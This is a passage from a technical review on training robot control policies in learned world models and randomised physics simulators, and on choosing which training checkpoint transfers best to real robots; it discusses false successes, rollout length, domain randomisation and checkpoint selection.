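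In an invented example, a robot arm can grip a cup by the handle, which actually works 60% of the time, or by the rim, which works 20% of the time. The policy that collected the training data used the rim in only 5% of its attempts, and from those few examples the world model wrongly learned that the rim grip works 90% of the time.

| Share of attempts using the rim | Success in the world model | Real success |
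|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.5% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 22% |

Training in the world model rewards the rim grip, so the policy shifts toward it, moving down the rows of the table. More simulated attempts in the world model would not reveal the mistake. A hundred real attempts halfway through training would include about fifty rim grips, roughly forty of them failures, and refitting the model to these attempts would remove most of the error. This problem is the optimisation bias described earlier, except that the errors can grow as the policy moves away from the model's training data.

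Two other things make false successes more likely. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so a small early error can make the rest of a rollout inaccurate. Many world models for robots are also trained mostly on successful human demonstrations, with few examples of failure, so they tend to predict success.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, measured the effect of missing data separately from the effect of training. They ran a fixed policy for putting a bowl on a plate in a physics simulator, an ordinary video world model, and a version of that model they had improved by a method described below. Some of the bowl's starting positions were within the range of the training data and some were outside it. Each row covers 25 starts.

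| Task and bowl position | Success in physics simulator | Predicted by ordinary world model | Predicted by improved world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, inside range | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| First task, outside range | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Second task, inside range | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Second task, outside range | 68% | 88% | 76% |

In the first task, the policy failed from every unfamiliar position, but the ordinary world model showed it succeeding in more than a third of cases. A policy training inside that model would have received rewards for those false successes. The effect was much weaker in the second task, so situations outside the training data do not always produce large errors.

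### Stopping when too few models show an improvement

One early safeguard was to train several world models on the same data. Networks that start from different random weights tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where they are scarce. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) used this to decide when to stop updating the policy. Write Ĵ_i(π) for the return that model i predicts for policy π. With K models, the share that predict an improvement is

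(1/K) · Σ 1[ Ĵ_i(π_new) > Ĵ_i(π_old) ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The method checks this share after every five policy updates and continues while it is above 70%. With five models, at least four must therefore predict an improvement. When the share drops too low, the policy goes back to the real environment to collect new data, the models train on them, and another round begins. The rule is a form of early stopping, but it ends one round and not the whole run.

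The paper compares this rule with several alternatives. Stopping after a fixed number of updates (5 or 50) worked well only if the number suited the task. The ensemble did well across environments without the need to tune this number.

Surprisingly, stopping training based on the policy's true return was not the best option, because it limited exploration and led to a poor world model. A policy trained slightly too long reaches states where the model is wrong, and the next batch of real data can then correct those errors. Training too long has no such benefit if the policy goes straight from the world model to its final use, because there is no further round of data collection.

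Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all learn from the same recordings and may share an error.

The world model's own training length matters too. With too few updates it fits the data poorly, and with too many it overfits. *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard, 2023) sets aside some real experience and tests the model on it at regular intervals. If the error has fallen since the last test, the sampling of new experience continues with 1.3 times as many model updates per environment step, and otherwise the update rate is cut by the same factor. On 26 Atari games and a set of simulated control tasks, this method improved on the default fixed rate and was competitive with the best rate from an extensive search. It makes the model more accurate on the kind of data already collected, but cannot show how the model behaves in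 situations that only a future policy might reach.

### Keeping imagined rollouts short

Another approach limits how far each rollout can drift. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which starts from a state the agent has actually visited, runs the current policy in the world model for k steps, and trains on the result. Each rollout starts from a real state, so errors can build up over only k steps.

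The paper bounds the difference between the policy's real return and its return under this scheme. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m the world model's error under the current policy, both as total variation distances. The bound is

2·r_max × [ γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m/(1−γ) ].

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the first two terms are the cost of relying on old data and shrink as rollouts get longer, while the third is the cost of model error and grows in proportion to k. The first two terms add up to γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ)², so lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps changes the bracket by

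(ε_m − γ^k·ε_π) / (1−γ).

An extra step therefore tightens the bound as long as γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the model error is above 0.1, the bound is tightest when the model isn't used at all. At these values the bound allows errors many times larger than the highest possible return, so it is useless as a guarantee and only shows how the best length depends on the two errors.

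In practice MBPO used much shorter rollouts. On the hopper, they started at one step and grew to 15 as the model gained data. Rollouts this short cannot show whether the hopper eventually falls, so MBPO also trains a value estimate that covers later rewards. Without something like this estimate, short rollouts can harm the policy. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case the policy optimises only the immediate reward. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed length with one that adapts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

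MBPO also keeps collecting real data during training. If it stopped, both errors could grow as the policy changed, and a rollout length that was safe at the start might not stay safe.

### Robot policies trained on generated video

The newest world models generate video, and researchers use them to train vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies first learn by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can then improve them, but it needs many attempts, and on a real robot somebody has to reset the objects after each one.

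In most of these systems, a second network classifies the generated video as a success or failure. A false success can therefore occur because the video shows something that would not happen in reality or because the second network misclassifies the video.

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on a large collection of robot recordings, then trained it further on the policy's own attempts. The second step was meant to reduce false successes, because the original recordings contained few failures. They also used the model to generate complete attempts, since success is hard to judge from a short clip.

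The policy updates used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. The policy makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and each is scored 1 or 0. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with one success, the success gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If that one success is false, the update pushes the policy strongly towards whatever produced it, whereas a false success in a group with seven successes gets an advantage of only about 0.35. False successes are therefore most dangerous on tasks that the policy rarely completes.

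On four tasks in a physics simulator, WMPO raised average success from 33.6% to 47.1% using 128 attempts per task outside the world model, and to 57.6% using 1,280. GRPO applied directly to the same numbers of attempts reached 33.2% and 37.1%. When a real robot had to fit a square block over a peg with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%. Each policy had only 30 trials, so the increase amounts to five successes and could easily be due to chance.

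The judge in WMPO had an F1 score, which penalises both false and missed successes, of more than 0.95. But even an accurate judge cannot detect errors in the video itself.

### Refreshing the model with new attempts

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the policy's own failures improve a world model. They took 50 clips of a robot handling objects, replayed the recorded actions in two versions of a video model, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. For these tasks, one version was trained only on expert demonstrations, and the other was also trained on the policy's own attempts.

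| Training data for these tasks | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and policy attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

When the simulator was trained only on demonstrations, 11 of the 39 successes in its generated clips were false. Adding the policy's attempts to the training data cut this to 1 of 27, though the simulator also missed two more real successes. That is still better for training a policy, because learning the wrong behaviour from a false success is worse than wasting an example by missing a real one.

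VLAW ran two rounds with a real robot arm, on tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping snacks and wiping a whiteboard. In each round, the robot made 50 attempts per type of task, the world model trained on them, and the policy then produced 500 imagined attempts per task. A vision-language model kept only the attempts it classified as successful with enough confidence. Guo and colleagues then trained the policy to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined, for 2,000 steps. Unlike repeated reinforcement learning against the world model, this method keeps the imagined data fixed during each round, so training cannot keep steering the policy toward new errors in the model.

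The robot's real-world success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Imagined attempts contributed 11.6 of those points, so most of the gain came from real experience. VLAW tested the robot only between rounds, not during them, so it can't show whether a longer policy update would have started to do harm.

### Imagined and real success during training

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on training length. They plot a policy's success in the world model and in the target environment throughout training. The target environment is LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks in a physics simulator, although they label it the real environment in the plot.

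The researchers began with a video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy. When this model stayed fixed, the policy's success in it could keep improving while its success in LIBERO lagged. They then updated the model with 1,000 attempts by the partly trained policy, after which success in the model and success in LIBERO agreed more closely.

This is a growing transfer gap, as the argument about fixed models predicts. It isn't simulator overfitting as defined earlier, because Jiang and colleagues describe performance in the target lagging rather than falling. The two curves may also measure slightly different things, since some imagined attempts start partway through a task.

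Another comparison shows that it matters whose attempts are in the new data. The figures are average success rates over two groups of ten LIBERO tasks.

| Data for the world model | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| No training in a world model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the partly trained one | 82.5% |

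A thousand more attempts by the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the newer one added 6.7. But the largest gain in the table, nearly 26 points, came from training in a model that was never refreshed. Stopping training when a gap first appeared between the curves could have lost much of that gain.

WoVR also limits false successes by starting some imagined attempts just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps in which to make errors before reaching that point. Without these later starts, average success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

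### How good does the model have to be?

A realistic-looking world model can still be a poor place to train a policy. For example, a misplaced finger at the moment of contact may make a grasp fail but change few pixels. *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a world model according to how well the policy performed in the target after learning in it. The model's next-frame predictions had 17% more pixel error than those of an ordinarily trained model, but policies trained in it succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often than WMPO's, averaged over five physics simulators. The method needs fresh attempts in the target at every update of the world model (30 in the main experiments), which reduces the savings that make a learned simulator attractive.

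GroundedDream instead trains the world model with a critic, a separate network that compares several seconds of generated video with a recording of what the same actions really did. The critic compares features that describe how the scene evolves, rather than raw pixels, and the world model learns to reduce the differences. In pairs of one successful and one failed action sequence, the successful one scored higher 71% of the time on the ordinary model's video and 85% of the time on video from the model trained with the critic.

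Liu and colleagues then froze each model and trained policies inside it. Their real robot had two arms and performed four tasks: standing a bottle upright, putting a pen in a container, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. WoVR's tests on two other robots allow a similar comparison, with WMPO as the simpler method.

| Real robot | Starting policy | Simpler world model | Improved world model | Trials per policy |
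|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundedDream, two-armed robot | 31.0% | 39.0% | 51.0% | 200 |
| WoVR, Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% | 90 |
| WoVR, Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% | 90 |

Both world models in GroundedDream learned from the same 80 recordings per task, so extra data does not explain the 12-point difference between them. Chance variation in the trials is also unlikely to explain it (p = 0.016).

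Training in the flawed simulators apparently helped as well. The ordinary model in GroundedDream raised success by 8 points overall, with gains on all four tasks. That is 16 more successes in 200 trials, which is not significant on its own by the usual standard, but the simpler method also did better on both of WoVR's robots. Policies can still learn useful behaviour from an inaccurate world model, at least over training runs of this length.

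Liu and colleagues also checked whether the rewards became less reliable during training. For one bowl-placing task, they recorded the policy's actions in each world model after 0, 25 and 50 rounds of reinforcement learning and replayed them in the physics simulator. The table shows how well the imagined rewards matched the outcomes in the simulator, as an F1 score averaged over successes and failures.

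| Training round | Ordinary world model | Aligned world model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 70.0% |
| 25 | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 86.2% |

The same type of judge scored about 93.5% by this measure on videos from the physics simulator, so much of the disagreement at the start probably came from the generated videos.

Agreement rose for both world models, even though neither received new data. It should have fallen if the policies had increasingly exploited the models. It may have risen because a better policy produces cleaner attempts, whose outcomes are easier to predict. However, the score does not count false successes separately, and the test covers one task and one training run per model. Fifty rounds also amount to only 150 policy updates, too few to show the effect of a long run against a fixed model.

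## Training across many simulator settings

Collecting new data for a world model removes some of the errors that a policy could exploit. Domain randomisation instead varies the simulator's errors. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay, usually from a range around the measured value, and keeps them until the episode ends. The policy usually does not observe these values, so the same network weights have to work for all of them.

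### How variation changes what training rewards

In the earlier two-parameter calculation, target return fell after an early peak because the best value of the timing trick, y, was 1 in the simulator but 0 in the target. Suppose instead that the best y is 1 in half of the training simulators and −1 in the other half. Their effects on y cancel, so y stays at 0 while balance, x, still rises to 1. Target return then rises throughout training, so stopping early would only reduce the gain. Source return levels off at −0.1 instead of 0 because no policy is optimal in both kinds of simulator.

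If half the simulators favour y = 0.5 and half favour y = 1.5, the average gradient is the same as for a single simulator at y = 1, and target return falls exactly as before. Randomisation therefore helps only if the trick fails in enough simulators.

### Four training objectives

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the simulators. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, proposed training on only the simulators where the policy does worst. RARL, the adversarial method used on the hopper, keeps one simulator and adds a second network that pushes the robot. With θ for the policy's weights and ξ for the simulator's parameters, as before, the objectives are:

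| Training method | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One nominal simulator, ξ₀ | J(θ, ξ₀) |
| Average over simulators | E[ J(θ, ξ) ] |
| Worst fraction q (EPOpt) | E[ J(θ, ξ), given that J(θ, ξ) ≤ c ] |
| Adversary ν (RARL) | min over ν of J(θ, ξ₀, ν) |

In the third row, c is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction q of the simulators. Setting q = 1 gives the average, and a very small q comes close to the worst case.

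The choice of objective can change which policy counts as best. Here are invented returns for three hopper policies at five equally likely torso masses:

| Torso mass | Fast policy | Steady policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 4 (nominal) | 3,200 | 3,100 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Average | 1,760 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
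| Worst fifth | 400 | 1,400 | 2,300 |

The fast policy scores highest at the nominal mass, the steady one on average, and the cautious one in the worst fifth of cases. Suppose training has reached the steady policy and further updates could turn it into the fast one. This change would raise the score in the nominal simulator by 100 points, so longer training there favours it. The same change would lower the average score across settings by 740 points, so training on the average objective does not favour it.

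### Training on the worst cases

Each iteration of EPOpt draws 240 simulators and runs one episode in each. With q = 0.1, the algorithm keeps the 24 episodes with the lowest returns and updates the policy on those alone, using TRPO, a predecessor of PPO.

Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained hoppers at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and found them unstable at even slightly different masses. They then varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together. After 200 iterations they tested the policies over a grid of these parameters:

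| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 |
| Average over simulators | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 |

Averaging over simulators nearly doubled the mean return. Training on the worst 10% lowered that mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th-percentile return. Training on the worst 5% instead reduced both figures, perhaps because only 12 episodes were left for each update. With one episode per simulator, the algorithm also cannot distinguish a difficult simulator from an unlucky start.

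The method needs some ordinary training first. Learning was unstable when q was small from the start, possibly because the policy saw too few successes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first 100 iterations and only the worst ones for the last 100.

Another experiment fixed the torso mass at 6 while varying the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. Randomising some parameters can therefore partly protect against errors in others.

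*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid listing the parameters by treating modelling errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. An adversary applies these forces; on the hopper, it pushes the foot. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the robot's policy fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because the robot's policy could overfit to a fixed pattern of pushes.

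An adversary that can push too hard makes the task impossible. An adversary can also learn faster than the robot's policy. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), this leads to overly aggressive pushes and unstable training. Training with an adversary still requires choosing a checkpoint, since Ada and colleagues found that hopper policies from late in RARL training handled fewer torso masses than earlier ones.

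### Tests on laboratory machines

Muratore and colleagues tested randomised training on two physical machines. The ball balancer uses two motors to tilt a plate and bring a ball to the centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared EPOpt and SPOTA, their own method for randomised training, with PPO trained in one nominal simulator.

The PPO policies solved both tasks in simulation. On the real ball balancer, they failed in 38 of 40 trials, five from each of eight starting positions. On the real cart-pole, they failed in all 10. The randomised policies succeeded in most cases, although they also did worse on the cart-pole than on the ball balancer. The researchers suspect this was due to wear in a plastic gear, which the simulator did not model.

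Muratore and colleagues also changed one parameter at a time in simulation. SPOTA and EPOpt maintained their performance over a wider range of ball mass, friction and motor delay than PPO did. All three were equally insensitive to the size of a motor gear. EPOpt performed somewhat worse near the nominal values but better in difficult conditions such as low friction.

This is good evidence that randomisation helped on these machines. However, the researchers compared finished policies, so it is unclear whether the PPO policies would have worked on the robots earlier in training.

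Policies trained in a nominal simulator sometimes transfer. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a cart-pole balancing policy without randomisation. It worked on the real machine and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. They stopped training once the policy could balance for 20 simulated seconds in 95% of episodes. The simulator, the learning algorithm or this stopping point could explain why the outcome differed from that of Muratore and colleagues' nominal policies.

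Swinging the pole up from below was harder. Xu and Tran trained seven controllers for this, each for 3 million steps, and only one worked on the machine. Its training had varied three motor parameters by up to 5%. The failures included controllers trained with no randomisation, with four parameters varied by up to 10%, and with all physical parameters varied by up to 10%. More variation was not better here, but the comparison changed the number of parameters and the size of the ranges at the same time, and each setting had only one training run.

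Average reward in the undisturbed simulator poorly predicted which controller would work. Five of the six controllers that failed scored higher than the one that succeeded, including one that never got the pole upright even in simulation. A simulated test with strong noise was more informative, since only the successful controller got the pole upright in all 100 episodes.

### Widening the ranges as training goes on

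The best evidence on training length under variation comes from OpenAI's work with a five-fingered robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges of simulator parameters as the policy improves. Training starts in a single simulator with parameters measured on the robot. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and draws the others at random from their ranges. Once it has enough results for that edge, it moves the edge outward if the average score is high and inward if it is low.

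Akkaya and colleagues first used the method on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to a series of target orientations. Each trial's score is the number of consecutive successes, up to 50. They tested three checkpoints from one training run and a policy trained for the same time on fixed ranges chosen by hand. The reported scores are means over 500 simulated trials or 10 real ones, and those for real trials include the standard error.

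| Ranges | Days of training | Score in simulation | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.64 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Automatic | 4.37 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Automatic | 13.76 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Fixed | 13.78 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |

With automatic ranges, the score on the robot kept rising. The first increase could be chance, but the second is probably too large to be. Stopping training at four days would have lost most of the final performance.

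However, the simulator's ranges also became about 2.7 times wider on average between the first and last checkpoints (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported entropies), so the result does not separate the effects of more training and more variation. Training time alone was not enough, since the fixed-range policy trained just as long and did badly on the robot. Its simulated score was the highest of the four, but the simulated test used the same ranges as its training. Akkaya and colleagues did not test its earlier checkpoints on the robot, so its performance there may have improved, worsened or stayed the same during training.

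In another experiment, they trained policies from scratch with the ranges of simulator settings fixed at four different widths, and tracked them in a separate simulated test. Policies learned more slowly with wider ranges, and the automatic method reached a high score faster than training at any fixed width. They report no decline late in training at any width, but they did not test these policies on the robot.

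Two larger block-turning runs, with even wider ranges, scored 16.0 and 32.0 on the robot. For the Rubik's cube, the best policy trained for months. It averaged 26.8 of the 43 successful moves needed for a full scramble and completed all 43 in 2 of 10 trials. A policy trained for about two weeks averaged 3.8. The gain was not due to training length alone, because the researchers also changed the network, the simulator and other settings during those months, and used about four times as much computing power at a time.

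Randomised training does not always give such a steady rise, as the scattered checkpoint scores of Zhou and colleagues' one-legged balancing policy show.

### Training in several physics engines at once

Changing masses and friction doesn't change how the simulator computes contact, so every setting in the range can share the same flaw. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a humanoid policy in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at the same time, then tested it in MuJoCo, a physics engine it had never encountered. The policy had to imitate 14 recorded human motions, and an attempt failed if the robot's body strayed more than half a metre from the reference on average. They did not randomise parameters in these runs.

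| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

Training in all three engines gave the best of these five results. It beat training in IsaacGym alone by only 6.4 percentage points, less than one motion in 14, so most of the benefit may come from including IsaacGym. Using all three would still help someone who doesn't know in advance which engine is closest to the target, since training in IsaacSim alone did far worse.

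The policy trained in IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded in every test in both engines but failed nine times out of ten in MuJoCo. A policy can therefore fit two simulators perfectly and still transfer no better than one trained in a single simulator. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of engines has a smaller transfer gap than any single engine, assuming that the best possible mixture is closer to reality than each engine alone and that training uses this mixture, but their theorem does not provide a way to find it.

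They also compared the approach with ordinary parameter randomisation on one motion. Training in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomised parameters gave 10% success in MuJoCo. Training in both engines without parameter randomisation also gave 10%, while training in all three engines gave 100%.

Training in one engine after another worked less well. Policies trained in three engines in turn did worse than those trained in two, by 10.7 percentage points in IsaacGym, even though both groups had trained there. Lei and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Training in a new simulator can thus undo what a policy learned in an old one, unless training also continues in the old one.

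Training ran for 10,000 to 20,000 iterations, depending on the difficulty of the motion. The published scores are for finished policies, so they don't show whether success in MuJoCo was still rising when training ended. The team also ran policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and describes every transfer as successful, but gives no success rates and no comparison with a single engine.

### The costs of variation

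Policies can still transfer poorly to a target outside the sampled range, as probably happened with OpenAI's robot hand. An earlier block-turning policy, trained on manually tuned ranges, averaged 18.8 successes on the robot. When Akkaya and colleagues reran it after hardware changes, it averaged 4.0.

A few episodes in the target can show where to set the ranges. Rajeswaran and colleagues started with simulated hoppers whose mass and friction were far from the target's, then shifted the distribution towards values that better explained what happened in each target episode. After five episodes, they had a policy that could hop without falling. A policy trained from scratch in the target with TRPO would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to match their policy after 11.

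Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious, because its actions have to be acceptable in every simulator instead of ideal in one. Memory can reduce this caution by letting a policy infer which simulator it is in. The Rubik's cube policy had a memory, and in simulation its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, while later flips took about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the next flip was slower again.

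Variation makes learning slower and sometimes prevents it. When Xu and Tran varied four parameters by the full 10% from the start, the controller never learned to swing the pole up. It did learn when they widened the ranges gradually over 500 episodes. But another controller learned with all parameters varied by 10% from the start, and each setting was run only once, so the failure may have been due to chance. Using several engines also slows training. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, an iteration took 5.0 seconds with three engines and 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym alone, because each iteration ends only when the slowest engine finishes.

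Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that excessive randomisation makes policies conservative, and that an accurate simulator can also hinder learning. Policies for walking robots usually explore by adding random changes to each joint's target angle, and a controller turns the difference between the target and actual angles into a torque. A larger robot needs a stiffer controller to hold itself up. If every dimension grows by a factor c, the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the motors' maximum torque only as c³. The same random change in joint angle therefore uses twice as large a share of the available torque on a robot twice the size, so the motors hit their limits and much of the exploration is wasted.

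Their alternative is to learn the movement first and then adapt it to the robot. For the Apollo humanoid, they first trained a walking policy in a simplified simulator with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose as this policy walked. They then trained a new policy in an accurate MuJoCo model, rewarding it for following the predicted poses, and ran that policy on the robot without further training. It does not matter if the first policy exploits the simple simulator's physics, because only its movements carry over, and the second policy has to reproduce them under realistic forces. Morgenstein and colleagues report that the method worked on Apollo, but they do not compare it with training directly in the accurate model, so it is unclear whether the extra stage was necessary.

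## Choosing when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Even after training a policy in varied simulators, someone has to choose which checkpoint to put on the robot. Return in the source simulator is the easiest measure to use, but it can mislead. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained robot-arm policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small network, called an editor, to correct its actions. They trained six versions of the editor on the same 16 simulated tasks, then tested them on 18 new ones. One version succeeded 85.6% of the time on its training tasks but only 23.1% on the new tasks, about the same as the policy with no editor. Another succeeded only 56.9% of the time on its training tasks but 39.2% on the new ones. The experiment changed the tasks rather than the physics, and it compared finished editors rather than checkpoints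 from one training run, but choosing between these two by source score would have favoured the one that did worse on new tasks.

Success in the training simulator is sometimes a good enough guide to which checkpoint to keep. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested intermediate checkpoints on a real robot while reinforcement learning continued in simulation. Real success generally rose with simulated success, so the researchers chose checkpoints by when simulated success levelled off. However, their training also used real demonstrations to limit drift, which a hopper trained only in MuJoCo doesn't have.

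Other methods need some information about the target that training did not use.

### Simulators between the source and the target

In supervised learning, people hold back part of the data as a validation set and stop training when the error on it starts to rise. Ada and colleagues propose an equivalent for transfer. They save checkpoints at regular intervals from runs with different settings, then test them on "proxy validation tasks", which are simulators whose parameters lie between the source and the target, but closer to the target. For a hopper trained with a torso mass of 3.5 and intended for a mass of 7, one could test every checkpoint at masses 5 and 6 and keep the best.

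Testing checkpoints this way takes little compute. Running 32 episodes of up to 1,000 steps for each of 100 checkpoints on each of two proxy tasks takes at most 6.4 million steps. That is just over 1% of the simulated experience used to train Singh and Makhabel's small walking robot.

Ada and colleagues picked their checkpoints by target score, so they did not test the method, but some of their results support it. The humanoid with the careful gait scored poorly in the source, yet someone using a proxy at 1.5 times normal gravity would have selected it for a target at 1.75. The results for their entropy-regularised hopper are less encouraging. They suggest that torso masses 5, 6 and 7 can serve as proxies for one another, but the checkpoint they chose for that range did much better at mass 7 than at 5 or 6. Either proxy would therefore have underestimated its performance for a target at mass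 7.

The method also requires guessing how the target differs from the simulator. Testing on a proxy at half gravity would have ruled out the careful humanoid. With a real robot, developers may not know whether friction is higher or lower than in the simulator, so it is safer to use proxies that vary in every plausible direction and compare the checkpoints' worst scores.

### SPOTA: adding simulators until a limit is low enough

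SPOTA, the procedure by Muratore and colleagues, requires a range of simulators instead of a specific guess. It works in rounds:

1. Draw n_c simulators at random and train a candidate policy on them, using PPO for 400 iterations.
2. Draw n_r new simulators and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in the simulators that the reference trained on, and record how much higher the reference's return is.
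4. Average these differences and calculate an upper confidence limit for the average.
5. If the limit is no higher than a threshold β, keep the candidate. Otherwise increase n_c and n_r and begin another round.

In step 3, both policies face the same starting positions and sensor noise, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. If the candidate beats a reference, the algorithm looks for another of the 20 references that does better in that simulator. If none does, it records a difference of zero.

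The confidence limit comes from bootstrapping, a way to estimate the uncertainty of an average by resampling the data. Let Ḡ be the average of the 20·n_r differences. The algorithm draws 20·n_r values from them at random, allowing repeats, and averages the draw. After 1,000 such draws, it finds the value Q that 5% of the resampled averages fall below, and sets

U = 2Ḡ − Q.

For example, suppose Ḡ is 42 and Q is 36. In 95% of draws, the resampled average was no more than 6 points below Ḡ, so the true average might be 6 points above Ḡ, which makes U 48. With β = 50, training would stop. Muratore and colleagues set β to 50 for the ball balancer and 60 for the cart-pole, each around 6% of the highest possible discounted return. The final values of U were 46.4 and 55.1, respectively.

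SPOTA determines when to stop adding simulators, but it fixes each training run at 400 iterations and doesn't check whether an earlier checkpoint, such as the one at iteration 200, was better. One can rank the checkpoints of a single run without reference policies by drawing new simulators from the same ranges and comparing the checkpoints' average returns in them.

A low limit can also be misleading. If PPO fails to find good reference policies, the candidate looks close to the best possible, and starting each reference from the candidate's weights makes this more likely. The limit may also fall between rounds even if the candidate hasn't improved. At the start n_r is 1, so each reference can specialise in a single simulator and is very hard for the candidate to match. With more simulators, each reference also has to perform well across all of them, and the optimisation bias derived earlier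 shrinks.

Muratore and colleagues interpret the result as a probability of about 95% that the candidate loses no more than β in a new simulator. The formula supports the weaker claim that the average loss over simulators is below β, but the loss in a particular simulator could be larger. Checking the limit after every round also gives a poor candidate several chances to pass by luck. Most importantly, the guarantee, like the bias formula, covers only targets from the sampled distribution.

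The procedure takes a lot of compute because each round trains 21 policies. With the initial settings of n_c = 5 and n_r = 1, the candidate gets only a fifth of the training data.

### A simulator held back for testing

New episodes in the training simulator share its flaws, but a different physics engine may not. Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint of their one-legged balancing policy by testing in MuJoCo, a different engine from the one used in training, and kept separate motions for the final test.

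Two more details of their method are worth copying. They gave the policy faulty sensor readings, including a slowly drifting error in the measured orientation, but judged success by the robot's true state. They also chose a new checkpoint every time they removed a component from the method. Without the robot's estimate of its centre of mass, for example, success fell from 98.9% to 55.6%. They had searched for the best checkpoint in both cases, so an unlucky stopping point probably doesn't explain the drop.

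The method assumes that the second simulator ranks similar policies in the same order as the target would, but in the swarm experiments a second simulator did no better than chance at ranking controllers of the same type. *DREAM* (2026) reports a better result from a simulator that reconstructs the robot's real workspace. On two tasks, it ranked three policies in the same order as the real robot, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, which doesn't matter if the only aim is to choose between policies. However, a random ranking of three policies would be correct one time in six, and neighbouring checkpoints may be much harder to rank.

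A held-back simulator also gradually loses its value if researchers keep adjusting the training to improve scores on it, because it becomes, in effect, part of the source domain.

### Scoring checkpoints from recordings

In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) rank checkpoints without running them. Their method needs a few recordings of successful attempts that were not part of the training data. They built it for robot policies in general but tested it on policies trained to imitate demonstrations, not on policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

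At each moment in a recording, the checkpoint sees what the robot saw and predicts an action. RACE measures the distance δ between the predicted and recorded actions, separately for each type of movement, such as translation and rotation. It then compares δ with a threshold η, which depends on how much the recorded actions vary in similar situations. The threshold is loose when the arm is moving through open space and tight when it is placing an object. The score for each type of movement is

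w = exp( −max(0, δ/η − 1) ),

so any deviation within the threshold gets a full score of 1. A formula that gives more weight to the lowest of these scores combines them into one score for the moment, p.

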